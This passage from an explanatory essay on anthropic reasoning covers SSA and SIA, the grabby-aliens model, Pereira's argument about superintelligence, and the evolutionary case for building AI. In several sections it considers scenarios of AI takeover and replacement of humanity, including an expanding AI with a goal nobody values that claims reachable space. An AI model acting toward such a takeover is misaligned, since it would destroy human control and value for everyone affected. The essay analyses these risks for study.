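Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool for these puzzles. His alternative, *anthropic decision theory*, assigns no probability to being a particular observer. It starts from what every observer would accept: the probability an outsider would give each world, what the observers care about, and that identical observers will make identical choices. Each observer can then work out which policy would be best if they all followed it.

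In the coin example, suppose every civilisation can buy a ticket that pays 1 unit if the world is crowded. If the ticket costs *c* and all of them buy it, the small world loses *c* in total, and the crowded world gains a million times (1 − *c*). Civilisations that care about total welfare should buy if

½ × 1,000,000 × (1 − *c*) > ½ × *c*,

which is true at any price up to about 0.999999. Civilisations that care about *average* welfare should buy only if ½ × (1 − *c*) > ½ × *c*, which means at a price below one half. The first group bets as if it accepted SIA and the second as if it accepted SSA, though they agree about all the facts. The results for selfish observers depend on what exactly selfishness means, and Armstrong finds that two versions of it lead to different decisions.

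This makes the presumptuous philosopher look less foolish. Someone who cares about total welfare has good reason to bet on the theory with more observers, because a trillion times as many people will win the bet if that theory is true. They can make that bet and still think the physicists should run their experiment.

*The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* applies the same approach to extinction. Giving one person an extra unit of welfare raises average welfare a thousand times more if 200 billion people ever live than if 200 trillion do. People who want to raise the average should therefore care a thousand times more about how their choices turn out if humanity ends early, so they act as if early extinction were more likely than they believe it is. Armstrong concludes that the Doomsday argument gives us no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants.

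Anthropic decision theory can help people decide how to bet, but we can't use it to work out how common civilisations are. The probabilities an outside observer would assign must come from biology and astronomy, and our existence doesn't improve them.

### Minds that come after us

If AI systems can be observers, they could greatly outnumber all the humans who have ever lived. Grace points out that whether SSA favours a future AI explosion then depends on whether AIs belong to our reference class. In such an explosion, AI would rapidly grow in power and take over much of the universe. If AIs are in our reference class, this would make us extremely early among observers, so SSA counts heavily against it. If they aren't, an explosion that ended human history would leave few humans after us, so SSA favours it for the same reason that it favours an early doomsday.

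Suppose 10¹¹ humans have been born so far and we initially consider two futures equally likely. In one, AI replaces us and 10⁵⁰ conscious AIs follow. In the other, there are no conscious AIs and 10¹⁴ humans live in total.

| Rule | Odds after taking our early position into account |
|---|---|
| SSA, with humans and AIs in the class | 10³⁶ to 1 for the human future |
| SSA, with only humans in the class | 1,000 to 1 for the AI explosion |
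| SIA | even |

The choice of reference class changes the odds between the two futures by a factor of 10³⁹. The self-indication assumption (SIA) leaves the odds even because both futures contain the same number of people in our exact position. However, Grace has argued that SIA counts against an AI explosion once we consider the Great Filter.

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, offers a reason for including AIs. Even without them, he notes, SSA has a problem: many animals are probably conscious to some degree, and they vastly outnumber us, so a random conscious observer on Earth would almost certainly not be human. He proposes weighting each observer-moment by the size of the mind that has it. He compares this to Earth's surface, where water is more typical than land because it covers more of it, although there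 are more countries than oceans. With this weighting, humans might be typical.

Pereira then considers AI systems that exceed the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His argument is as follows:

1. If we create one such system, we or the systems themselves will create many.
2. If there are many, nearly all conscious experience, weighted by the size of minds, will be theirs.
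3. By the weighted rule, we should expect to have typical minds, so such systems probably don't have most of that experience.
4. We will therefore probably not create any.

He means the conclusion to apply to the whole universe, because if other civilisations often created superintelligent AI, we would still be untypical. He also thinks the argument makes human-level AI somewhat less likely, just as learning that a road is less than 100 miles long makes it less likely to be more than 10 miles long.

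The weighting is open to doubt. Pereira adopts it because humans would otherwise be untypical, but a narrower reference class would solve that problem just as well. There is a case for leaving out mice, for example, because a mouse can't wonder how typical it is. The weighted rule also leads Pereira to expect human-level intelligence to be fairly common on planets with animals, which would make the last part of *q* large. That inference depends on comparing human minds with animal ones, so it fails if the class excludes mice and similar animals.

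The first premise is reasonable, and Pereira's argument works as well with one enormous mind as with many smaller ones. He also considers whether future computers might mostly simulate minds like ours, which would keep us typical. He argues that a computer can't do more work while running a simulation than it could otherwise, but accepts that it could simulate more people than the real world contains by leaving out most of the detail of their surroundings. He thinks such people would have impoverished lives and sees no reason to think we are among them. This partly answers the objection, though nobody knows how much detail could be left out before a simulated person noticed.

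The second premise requires the AI systems to be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued that a digital computer only manipulates symbols and understands nothing. Pereira replies that single neurons don't understand anything either, but a brain made of them does. If Pereira is right, a computer could be conscious. But a system with a thousand times our ability wouldn't necessarily have a thousand times as much experience, and nobody can currently measure how much experience a system has.

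*The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* draws a different conclusion from this weakness. If conscious AIs will fill the future, we should expect to be among them. We aren't, so perhaps AIs will fill the future without being conscious. Its author puts little weight on this conclusion and thinks it more likely that such reasoning from inside a civilisation is a poor guide to that civilisation's future.

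A commenter on the post tests the argument with two universes. In each, 10¹¹ humans build an AI that kills them, but in only one do 10⁵⁰ conscious AIs follow. A human who uses SSA concludes with near certainty that the AIs will not be conscious. Half of the humans live in the universe with conscious AIs, so half of those who reason this way are wrong. Another commenter replies that hardly anyone is wrong if we count the AIs as well. But a human already knows that they are not an AI, so whether the AIs guess correctly seems irrelevant. SIA gives a human even odds of being in either universe, which matches the share of humans in each.

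The third premise therefore fails for anyone who accepts SIA, and for anyone who uses Bostrom's narrower classes to exclude minds that know they are not human. For those who accept the premise, its effect is alarmingly strong. It gives odds of about 10³⁹ to one against a future with 10⁵⁰ conscious AIs. If engineers produced evidence that was a billion times more probable if such AIs were coming than if they weren't, the odds against would still be 10³⁰ to one, which is at least as presumptuous as anything SIA implies.

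The last step doesn't follow either, even if the earlier steps are correct. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to superintelligent AI that is conscious, 25% to superintelligent AI that isn't, and 25% to no superintelligent AI. If Pereira's rule eliminates the first possibility, the other two rise to 50% each. The chance of superintelligence falls from 75% to 50%, but the chance of unconscious superintelligence doubles. If unconscious AI would end human history now, while its absence would lead to a future with 10¹⁴ humans, the same rule favours unconscious AI by another thousand to one. Pereira's argument could therefore raise the probability we should give to an AI takeover, because a machine does not have to be conscious to take over.

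The table compares what the different approaches imply about civilisations and about the future.

| Approach | How common civilisations are | How many observers lie in the future |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with only humans in the class | our existence is no guide, if the universe is large enough to make someone like us likely somewhere | few humans, but possibly many AIs |
| SSA, with all observers in the class | our existence is no guide, if the universe is large enough to make observers likely somewhere | few of any kind, so civilisations rarely become enormous |
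| SSA, with Bostrom's narrower classes | the same | ordinary estimates stand if the class leaves out later observers |
| SIA | as common as the other evidence allows | ordinary estimates stand, if we consider only Earth |
| Pereira's weighted rule | fairly common on planets with animals | few conscious minds much larger than ours |
| Armstrong's decision theory | no answer, but those who value total welfare bet as if civilisations were common | no answer, but those who value average welfare act as if there were few |

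## Whether our early date implies that expanding civilisations will fill the universe

The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and some of its stars will shine for trillions of years. If civilisations can arise on planets around those stars, almost all of them will come after ours, which makes our early date surprising. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, suggest that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, so a civilisation like ours can only appear early. If they are right, many expanding civilisations already exist, but their light has not reached us yet.

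### Why we look early

About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly two thousand times as long. Hard steps make late arrival even more likely, because the chance of completing *n* of them grows with the *n*th power of the time available. With six hard steps, a planet habitable for 50 billion years is about a million times as likely to produce a civilisation as one habitable for 5 billion.

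Hanson and his co-authors combined this rule with estimates of when stars form and how long their planets last. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1% of all civilisations should have appeared by now, on nearly every set of assumptions they tried. With six hard steps, we would be among the earliest 11% even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years.

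We would not be early if planets around long-lived stars were barren. Most of these stars are red dwarfs, which are so dim that a planet must orbit very close to stay warm. It may then always keep the same side towards the star and be hit by its flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that this rules out civilisations only if life has to follow a path like the one it took on Earth. An ocean-covered planet, for example, might avoid most of these problems, though nobody knows whether it could produce a civilisation.

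The puzzle also depends on there being hard steps. If there are none, as Mills and colleagues think possible, an extra trillion years would make little difference.

### How a deadline would make our date ordinary

Hanson and his co-authors call a civilisation *grabby* if it spreads in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. They also assume that no civilisation like ours can arise in space that a grabby one already holds.

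A simplified calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the number of civilisations born since the Big Bang grows as the sixth power of time. If births continued until the universe was 100 billion years old, the share born by today would be

(13.8 / 100)⁶ ≈ 0.000007,

or seven in a million. If expanding civilisations filled all the room by the time the universe was 20 billion years old, the share would be (13.8 / 20)⁶, or about 11%. We would still be fairly early, but no longer surprisingly so. In the full model, the room disappears gradually as each civilisation spreads, so there is no single closing date.

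### Fitting the model to what we observe

The model needs three numbers: a power, a rate and a speed.

The power, which sets how steeply births increase with time, comes from the number of hard steps. Hanson and his co-authors put Earth's habitable window at about 5.4 billion years. Hard steps divide such a window into equal parts on average, so the length of one part indicates how many steps there were. The 1.1 billion years that Earth has left suggest about 4 steps, and the 0.4 billion years before life appeared suggest about 12. Hanson's team uses 6 as its middle estimate and treats anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

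The rate determines how many expanding civilisations arise in a given volume of space. The estimate of this rate assumes that today's date is a random draw from the dates when such civilisations arise. If the rate were much higher, the universe would have filled up before now, and if it were much lower, most expanding civilisations would appear long after us.

Hanson and his co-authors use our date as evidence about expanding civilisations even though we have not expanded and perhaps never will. They compare this to standing on a strange planet and judging from the way things bounce that you could jump 1.3 metres. That tells you something about the planet's gravity even if you never jump.

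The speed comes from the fact that we see no expanding civilisation in the sky. To see why this matters, suppose one began to spread a time *T* ago at speed *v*. Its light has reached everywhere within a distance *cT*, where *c* is the speed of light, and its ships have reached everywhere within *vT*. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the lit region that the ships have not yet reached is

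1 − (*v*/*c*)³.

Only people in that part can see the civilisation without already being inside it.

| Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Share of the lit region still unoccupied | Time between first light and first ships, a billion light years away |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 9 billion years |
| 50% | 87.5% | 1 billion years |
| 80% | 49% | 250 million years |
| 99% | 3% | 10 million years |

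A fast-expanding civilisation is hard to see because its ships have already reached almost everyone its light has reached. This is an observation selection effect, because if such a civilisation had started close enough for us to see it, it would probably have reached Earth already and we would not be here to observe it.

The formula and the table ignore the expansion of the universe. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) obtains the same share for an expanding universe by measuring volume on a grid that stretches with space. It assumes that the frontier keeps a constant speed relative to nearby galaxies, which is plausible if ships stop at galaxies along the way and set out again at full speed.

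In the model, expanding civilisations already hold between a third and a half of the universe when a typical new one arises. If they spread slowly, most newcomers would see at least one, usually covering a patch of sky much larger than the full Moon. Even at half the speed of light and with a power of 6, at least three-quarters of newcomers would see one. We see none, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that expanding civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light.

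The next table gives the range for the middle half of expanding civilisations in two of their simulations.

| | Power 6, half the speed of light | Power 12, three-quarters of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the universe when they are born | 15.3 to 21.2 billion years | 13.5 to 16.0 billion years |
| Time until they first meet another | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |

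Across all their simulations, they estimate that expanding civilisations now hold 40% to 50% of the universe and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If each civilisation keeps what it holds when it meets its neighbours, it ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Most of these galaxies would be small, since the Milky Way counts as about a thousand average galaxies in this count.

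### Many optimisers with borders

About 20 billion galaxies are within our reach. Dividing that number by the model's figures gives very roughly 700 to 200,000 expanding civilisations in a region that size. An optimiser from Earth would therefore be one of many. For hundreds of millions of years it could control everything it had reached, but then it would meet other civilisations on every side.

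The chance that an expanding optimiser is the only one in its domain, *s*, therefore depends on the domain. An optimiser could be a singleton until it had a neighbour within reach. After that, there could be a singleton only if the neighbours merged or one conquered the others. The model does not determine whether neighbours would fight or settle on peaceful borders.

On the figures above, an AI system that took over Earth would have at least 200 million years before it met a rival, so distant civilisations would not help anyone on Earth. The model therefore counts against a single ruler of the whole reachable universe, but not against a single ruler of Earth or the Milky Way.

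The second half of the paper's title, that quiet aliens are also rare, follows from comparing the number of civilisations that never expand with the number that do. Expanding civilisations are millions of galaxies apart, and if one civilisation in ten expanded, there would be only ten civilisations for each expanding one. We could expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in the Milky Way only if fewer than one in 10,000 expands. We could expect one there today only if fewer than one in 10 million expands, even if civilisations last a million years on average. So either *q* is small, or *a*, the chance that a civilisation produces an expanding optimiser, is tiny.

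### Whether our date is evidence for a deadline

The philosophers Simon Friederich and Sylvia Wenmackers deny that our early date implies that expanding civilisations will fill the universe. They point out that a future takeover of the universe cannot have caused us to appear when we did. At most, the prospect of a takeover makes our date less surprising.

Put that way, the argument has the same form as the Doomsday argument, with civilisations in place of people. In the simplified example, the deadline reduces the number of births by a factor of 5⁶, so under SSA our early date favours the deadline by 15,625 to 1.

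Friederich and Wenmackers reply, as Dieks did to the Doomsday argument, that the ratio has to multiply a prior probability that leaves out our date. To set that prior, we would have to imagine someone who knows which stars will have habitable planets, and for how long, but not when they themselves live. It is very hard to say how probable that person should find a universe full of expanding civilisations. If they gave it one chance in a million, learning our early date would raise this only to about 1.5%.

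They also show that the argument can be reversed. If expanding civilisations fill the universe, their members will vastly outnumber people in civilisations like ours and will mostly live much later. Suppose there will be a trillion of them for every person like us. If we count them all as observers, our chance of being outside an expanding civilisation is about one in a trillion. If no civilisation ever expanded, we would be certain to be outside one. This is evidence of about a trillion to 1 against expansion, which far outweighs the 15,625 to 1 in its favour.

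Hanson and his co-authors avoid this result by comparing us only with civilisations just before they expand. They use their jumping example to justify using our date even if we never expand, but it gives no reason to leave out everyone who lives later, so the reversal remains a serious problem for anyone who relies on SSA.

### Whether the assumptions hold

Friederich and Wenmackers's other objections concern the prior itself. The model requires civilisations that

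- spread close to the highest practical speed
- last for billions of years
- make visible changes
- prevent new civilisations from arising in their space
- are born at a rate that follows a power law.

Each requirement lowers the probability that all five hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be 33%. At 50% each, it would be 3%.

Travel between galaxies might be impossible, or every civilisation might destroy itself with its own technology. Friederich and Wenmackers also cite Carl Sagan and William Newman's suggestion that only societies that have given up aggression survive the invention of terrible weapons, and such societies may not want to conquer the galaxy.

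Hanson and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that the chance of any one civilisation expanding might be tiny, but point out that the few that did expand would have an enormous effect. Friederich and Wenmackers agree that an obstacle refutes the model only if it stops practically every civilisation, because we can treat a merely difficult obstacle as one more step. That makes the multiplication less damaging than it looks, though it doesn't help if intelligent life is so rare that expanding civilisations never meet.

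The assumption about visible changes is the easiest to doubt. Building collectors around every star takes time, and a civilisation that wants to keep spreading might prefer to keep sending out small probes that carry their own fuel. It might also expect to meet others and want to live alongside them. Conspicuous construction could then be a mistake, because it would use up resources a neighbour might want, suggest hostile intentions and reveal the civilisation's position to anyone planning an attack. Friederich and Wenmackers admit that these reasons are speculative, but think the reasons for expecting visible changes are no better.

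*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly argues that machines could spread through a galaxy without giving off the waste heat that the G-HAT survey looked for.

Hanson and his co-authors allow for this possibility. If the changes are too subtle for us to notice, we can no longer use the empty sky to estimate how fast civilisations expand, but the deadline argument still holds. Astronomers might also find the borders, which would appear as long circular arcs across the sky. The deadline argument fails only if expanding civilisations also let new ones arise among them. In that case we could be living inside one without knowing it, and we could infer nothing from our date about when they will fill the universe.

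### How the answer changes with the anthropic rule

Hanson and his co-authors implicitly use SSA, with civilisations at our stage as the reference class. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), Cook applied the same rule to a more detailed model and reached the opposite conclusion, finding a probability of about 85% that no other expanding civilisation will arise within our reach.

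The results differ because a deadline is only one way to make our date typical. Our date would also be typical if planets around long-lived stars cannot support civilisations. Cook's prior left this open, and our early date made it much more probable. He then tried a prior that gave only a 0.3% chance that planets stay habitable for at most 10 billion years. Taking our date into account raised that chance to 55%, and he still found a 58% chance that we are alone. Someone who is certain that long-lived stars can have civilisations should expect other expanders, as Hanson does.

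Cook also argues that Hanson and his co-authors change the reference class halfway through. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that have a similar habitable window, but they argue that we are early by comparing us with civilisations on all planets, including those that last for trillions of years. If we use only planets like Earth throughout, we are not especially early, because star formation will mostly end within about 50 billion years. If we use all planets throughout, our presence on a short-lived one suggests either that there were few hard steps or that long-lived planets are barren.

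A deadline could still reconcile many hard steps with long-lived planets, because it would cut off the extra time those planets provide. But a simpler explanation is that those planets are barren. We can't tell from our date which explanation is right, but evidence about the planets of red dwarfs could settle it.

SIA gives a very different answer. The table shows Cook's probability that we are alone in the observable universe, for three priors about how easily civilisations arise. The probabilities take into account that we see no expanding civilisation.

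| Rule | Optimistic prior | Middle prior | Pessimistic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, civilisations at our stage | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, members of expanding civilisations included | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| SIA | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

The choice between anthropic rules matters far more here than the choice of prior. SIA favours worlds with many civilisations in our exact position, at our date and in unoccupied space. Expanding civilisations reduce that number by occupying space.

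Olson and Ord found that when we are uncertain by many powers of ten about how often civilisations arise, SIA divides the prior probability of each value of *a*, the fraction of civilisations that expand, by *a* itself. It also divides the prior probability of each expansion speed by the cube of that speed. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that half of civilisations expand and that one in 200 does. SIA makes the lower value a hundred times more probable than the higher one, so its probability rises from 50% to 99%.

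The shift in beliefs about speed is even greater. Someone who began with even odds between 10% and 90% of the speed of light would become 99.9% confident of the lower speed. But many slow civilisations should be visible, so seeing none is evidence against the lower speed. After a survey that should have found 30% of the visible ones but found none, confidence in the lower speed falls to 73%. A perfect survey that found none would bring it back to 50%.

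Such a survey cannot undo the shift in *a*. A universe in which a smaller share of civilisations expand can have correspondingly more civilisations, and so about the same number of expanders. We therefore cannot learn by looking for expanders whether they are a large share of a few civilisations or a small share of many. This result is no more credible than SIA, which also supports the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion.

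### How much of the universe others would take

*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) uses SIA to estimate how much space other civilisations would leave for us. A simple version of the argument compares three hypotheses about the roughly 10²² stars in the observable universe.

| One civilisation for every | Expected civilisations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ stars | 10¹² | one of them would almost certainly have reached us |
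| 10²⁰ stars | 100 | we could easily have seen none |
| 10³⁰ stars | 0.00000001 | we would have seen none, but SIA disfavours this by 10¹⁰ to 1 |

SIA thus implies that expanding civilisations are about as common as they can be without one having already reached us. In Finnveden's full calculation, the median chance that an Earth-like planet produces one (*q* multiplied by *a*) is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

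Finnveden then simulated how these civilisations would spread at 80% of the speed of light. On average, ships from Earth were the first to reach only 5% of the space within their range. If nobody had left Earth, other civilisations would eventually have taken 64% of that 5%, and the rest would have stayed empty. When he varied the dates at which planets form and the time civilisations need to evolve, the 64% figure ranged only from about 50% to 80%.

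His assumption about speed also makes little difference, as long as ships can regain speed along the way. If ships were ten times slower, they could have reached us from only a thousandth of the volume. Civilisations could then be a thousand times more common without our having met any, and the two effects would cancel. The calculation still assumes that travel between galaxies is possible.

Averages like the 5% cover a wide range of outcomes. In one of Cook's example worlds, about 7,000 expanding civilisations arise in a region the size of the observable universe, and a civilisation from Earth gets about 0.1% of the reachable universe. In another, only about 150 arise, and Earth's civilisation gets 31%, roughly half of what it could have taken without neighbours.

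### What rarity does to the stakes

These shares affect how much would be lost beyond Earth if humanity lost control of its future. We treat all the space within our reach as 100 units and assume that a unit is worth 1 if people from Earth use it well, 0.5 if another civilisation has it, and nothing if it stays empty or goes to an AI with a goal that nobody values. The table compares a universe in which nobody else is within reach with Finnveden's average.

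| | Nobody else within reach | Finnveden's average |
|---|---|---|
| Space that an expander from Earth gets | 100 | 5 |
| Part of it that others would otherwise take | 0 | 3.2 |
| Loss if humanity dies out and nothing leaves Earth | 100 | 3.4 |
| Loss if an AI takes over and expands | 100 | 5 |

If humanity died out in a universe with neighbours, they would eventually use much of the space we had left, partly making up for the loss. An AI that took over and expanded would occupy that space itself, so the neighbours could not use it. Finnveden concludes that the presence of other civilisations does not lower the value of ensuring that whatever expands from Earth has good goals, but does lower the value of preventing extinction if what those civilisations do is good. If their use of space were as valuable as ours, preventing extinction would be worth 36% as much as if their use had no value.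 If they did more harm than good, preventing extinction would be worth more, because we would be keeping space from them.

An AI from Earth might also one day fight neighbouring civilisations. The outcome could depend on how people had designed the AI, if its goals and its way of dealing with strangers became fixed early on. Cook considers this the main practical reason to care about such distant encounters.

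Rarity therefore makes an AI takeover more harmful. In this example, an expanding AI would destroy twenty times as much value in a universe without neighbours as in Finnveden's crowded one, though people living on Earth at the time would lose as much in either. But the larger loss would give someone who put the chance of such a takeover at 10% no reason to change that figure.

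## Whether rare intelligence would mean that AI is hard to build

The rarity of intelligence would be some reason to expect no AI takeover if whatever makes intelligence hard to evolve also made it hard to build. People have more often used evolution to argue that AI can be built. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers reasoned that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, human engineers probably can too. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aircraft.

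### The evolutionary argument for AI

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the argument into steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
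5. Engineers will therefore probably build human-level AI before long.

The first step is well established, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant the fourth. The third depends on how good engineers are, which we can't learn from evolution. Someone who was confident that engineers could solve even problems that evolution can't solve would not need the argument.

The second step ignores the observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In one, brains can improve smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human intelligence, which evolves on most planets with life. In the other, human intelligence takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both scenarios, every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, so our existence doesn't show that intelligence was likely to evolve.

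Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrasts human intelligence with sonar. Humans don't descend from bats or dolphins, and we could have existed on a planet where no animal had sonar. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding it on Earth then favours the second possibility by 100 to 1. Finding human intelligence on Earth gives us no such evidence, because we would find it here however rarely it evolves.

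This objection shows only that supporters of the argument need better evidence for the second step, not that intelligence is hard to evolve.

### Rerunning evolution on a computer

Another version of the argument relies on computing power instead of ingenuity. Since evolution produced intelligence, engineers might be able to do the same by simulating evolution, even without understanding how intelligence works. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computation this would take.

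They count only the period since nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago, because engineers who already have computers don't need to evolve cells. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to include other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of its life. To fit a billion years into one, the simulation must also run a billion times faster than real life:

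10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second.

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the neuron models are. However, the amount of computation they quote for the crudest models would put the lower end at about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote reached 10¹⁶. If computers became ten times faster every 6.7 years, as ordinary ones recently had, reaching 10³⁷ would take about 140 years.

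Engineers could probably manage with much less computation, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Much of natural selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Avoiding this waste might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, but Shulman and Bostrom found no good way to estimate the reduction. Their figure also leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings, which could take an enormous amount of computation to simulate in detail. They doubt that this version of the argument can succeed.

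If evolution also needed luck, engineers would have to simulate many planets. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, they would need 1/*p* runs on average, which multiplies the computation by 1/*p*.

| Chance that one run produces human-level intelligence | Operations per second for one expected success in a year |
|---|---|
| certain | 10³⁷ |
| 1 in a million | 10⁴³ |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 10⁶⁷ |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰³⁷ |

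These runs start from the first nervous systems, so only luck after that point affects them. If *q* is tiny because life hardly ever begins, the first row could still be correct.

### What Earth's history can tell us despite the selection effect

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) lets us learn from events that our existence did not require. For example, octopuses and crows evolved their intelligence outside our own line of descent. The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, so evolving an octopus's intelligence from such a start is probably not extremely hard.

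Human intelligence might still be extremely hard to evolve from there. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but programmers can't easily adapt it to other tasks, and an octopus's brain might be just as difficult to build on. The common ancestor's nervous system might also, by luck, have had some obscure feature that made larger brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

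Shulman and Bostrom also use the hard-steps model, in which successful planets pass through a few very improbable steps at roughly even intervals. If Earth will remain habitable for another 1.1 billion years and there were seven hard steps, only 21% of planets with intelligence would have produced it as early as Earth did. With more than seven steps, the percentage would be even lower. Few of the steps are likely to be recent. If the last of the seven was human intelligence, there is less than a 1% chance that any of the other six happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

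This counts against the idea that our ancestors' brains improved through hundreds of separate strokes of luck. But it limits only the number of hard steps, and a single step could be hard enough to explain any degree of rarity. Some kinds of luck might also not affect the dates at all. Perhaps nervous systems appear quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that can't support high intelligence and that prevents better forms from evolving. Planets where intelligence evolved would look the same however common such dead ends were. Engineers can reach dead ends too, but they can abandon a design and start again.

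Shulman thinks SSA leaves three main possibilities:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once animals have simple nervous systems.
- There is a hard step between clever animals and humans.
- The common ancestor's nervous system was unusually easy to build on, and we see this only because we would not exist otherwise.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SSA, the evidence gives perhaps moderate support to the claim that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve.

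The self-indication assumption (SIA) overwhelmingly supports that claim. The easy scenario has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so SIA favours it by that factor. Even if the biological evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard scenario is false.

SIA rules out theories on which intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, and Shulman infers that it also favours theories on which AI is easy to design. It doesn't favour theories on which intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because intelligence would then have appeared much earlier on most planets, and we might expect to see other civilisations. Shulman's conclusion about AI hardly depends on any facts about brains, so anyone who doubts SIA should give it little weight.

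### From rare to hard to engineer

Suppose that technological civilisations really are extremely rare. What this means for engineers depends on which step was improbable.

| Improbable step | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|
| Origin of life | nothing, because computers don't have to begin as chemicals |
| Complex cells | nothing, because computers don't need cells |
| Nervous systems | little, because engineers have computers and can study living neurons |
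| A type of brain that is easy to build on | possibly a difficult design problem, though engineers can study existing brains |
| Human intelligence, starting from clever animals | the best reason to expect difficulty |

If the improbable step was an early type of brain, engineers might also face the main difficulty early. Shulman points out that AI might then advance from the abilities of a mouse or a chimpanzee to those of a human with little warning.

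Even if evolution was unlikely to produce humans from clever animals, the equivalent step need not be hard for engineers. Natural selection mostly tries small changes to what already exists and keeps those that help immediately. People can use theory and plan several steps ahead, which is how they achieved supersonic flight and nuclear fission, neither of which has evolved in any animal.

Intelligence might also be rare because its benefits seldom outweigh its drawbacks. A larger brain uses more energy and usually takes longer to mature, and an animal that is likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning. If these drawbacks explain why human intelligence evolved only once, the obstacle was a lack of selection for intelligence. AI companies don't face that obstacle, because they reward ability directly and can buy the electricity their systems need.

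Engineers also have the advantage that humans already exist. Language and cumulative culture may have been the hardest things for our ancestors to evolve, but people have since written down an enormous amount of what they know. A machine can learn from this writing without repeating the evolution that made it possible.

The rarity of intelligence is only weak evidence that AI is hard to build, as a simple example shows. Suppose there are four steps (life, complex cells, nervous systems and human intelligence), and each independently has a 20% chance of being extremely improbable. Suppose also that AI can be hard to build only if the last step was extremely improbable, and that in that case the chance is 50%. The overall chance that AI is hard is then 10%. If we learn that at least one of the four steps was extremely improbable, the chance that the last one was rises from 20% to 34%, and the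 chance that AI is hard rises from 10% to 17%. The rise would be larger if we had started out thinking that the last step was by far the most likely to be improbable.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

How soon engineers will build human-level AI depends on how hard the problem is and how good they are at solving it. Evolution provides evidence only about how hard the problem is. When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, evolution was a natural place to look for evidence because AI systems could do so little. Today's systems can do much more, so there is less reason to look to evolution.

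METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *50% time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds rapid progress in abilities useful for AI research. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of its levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that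 would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR also studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the company's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of help from AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

These measurements have serious limits. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with another that preserved its reasoning between requests. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in its study, according to Mother Jones' *The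 AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

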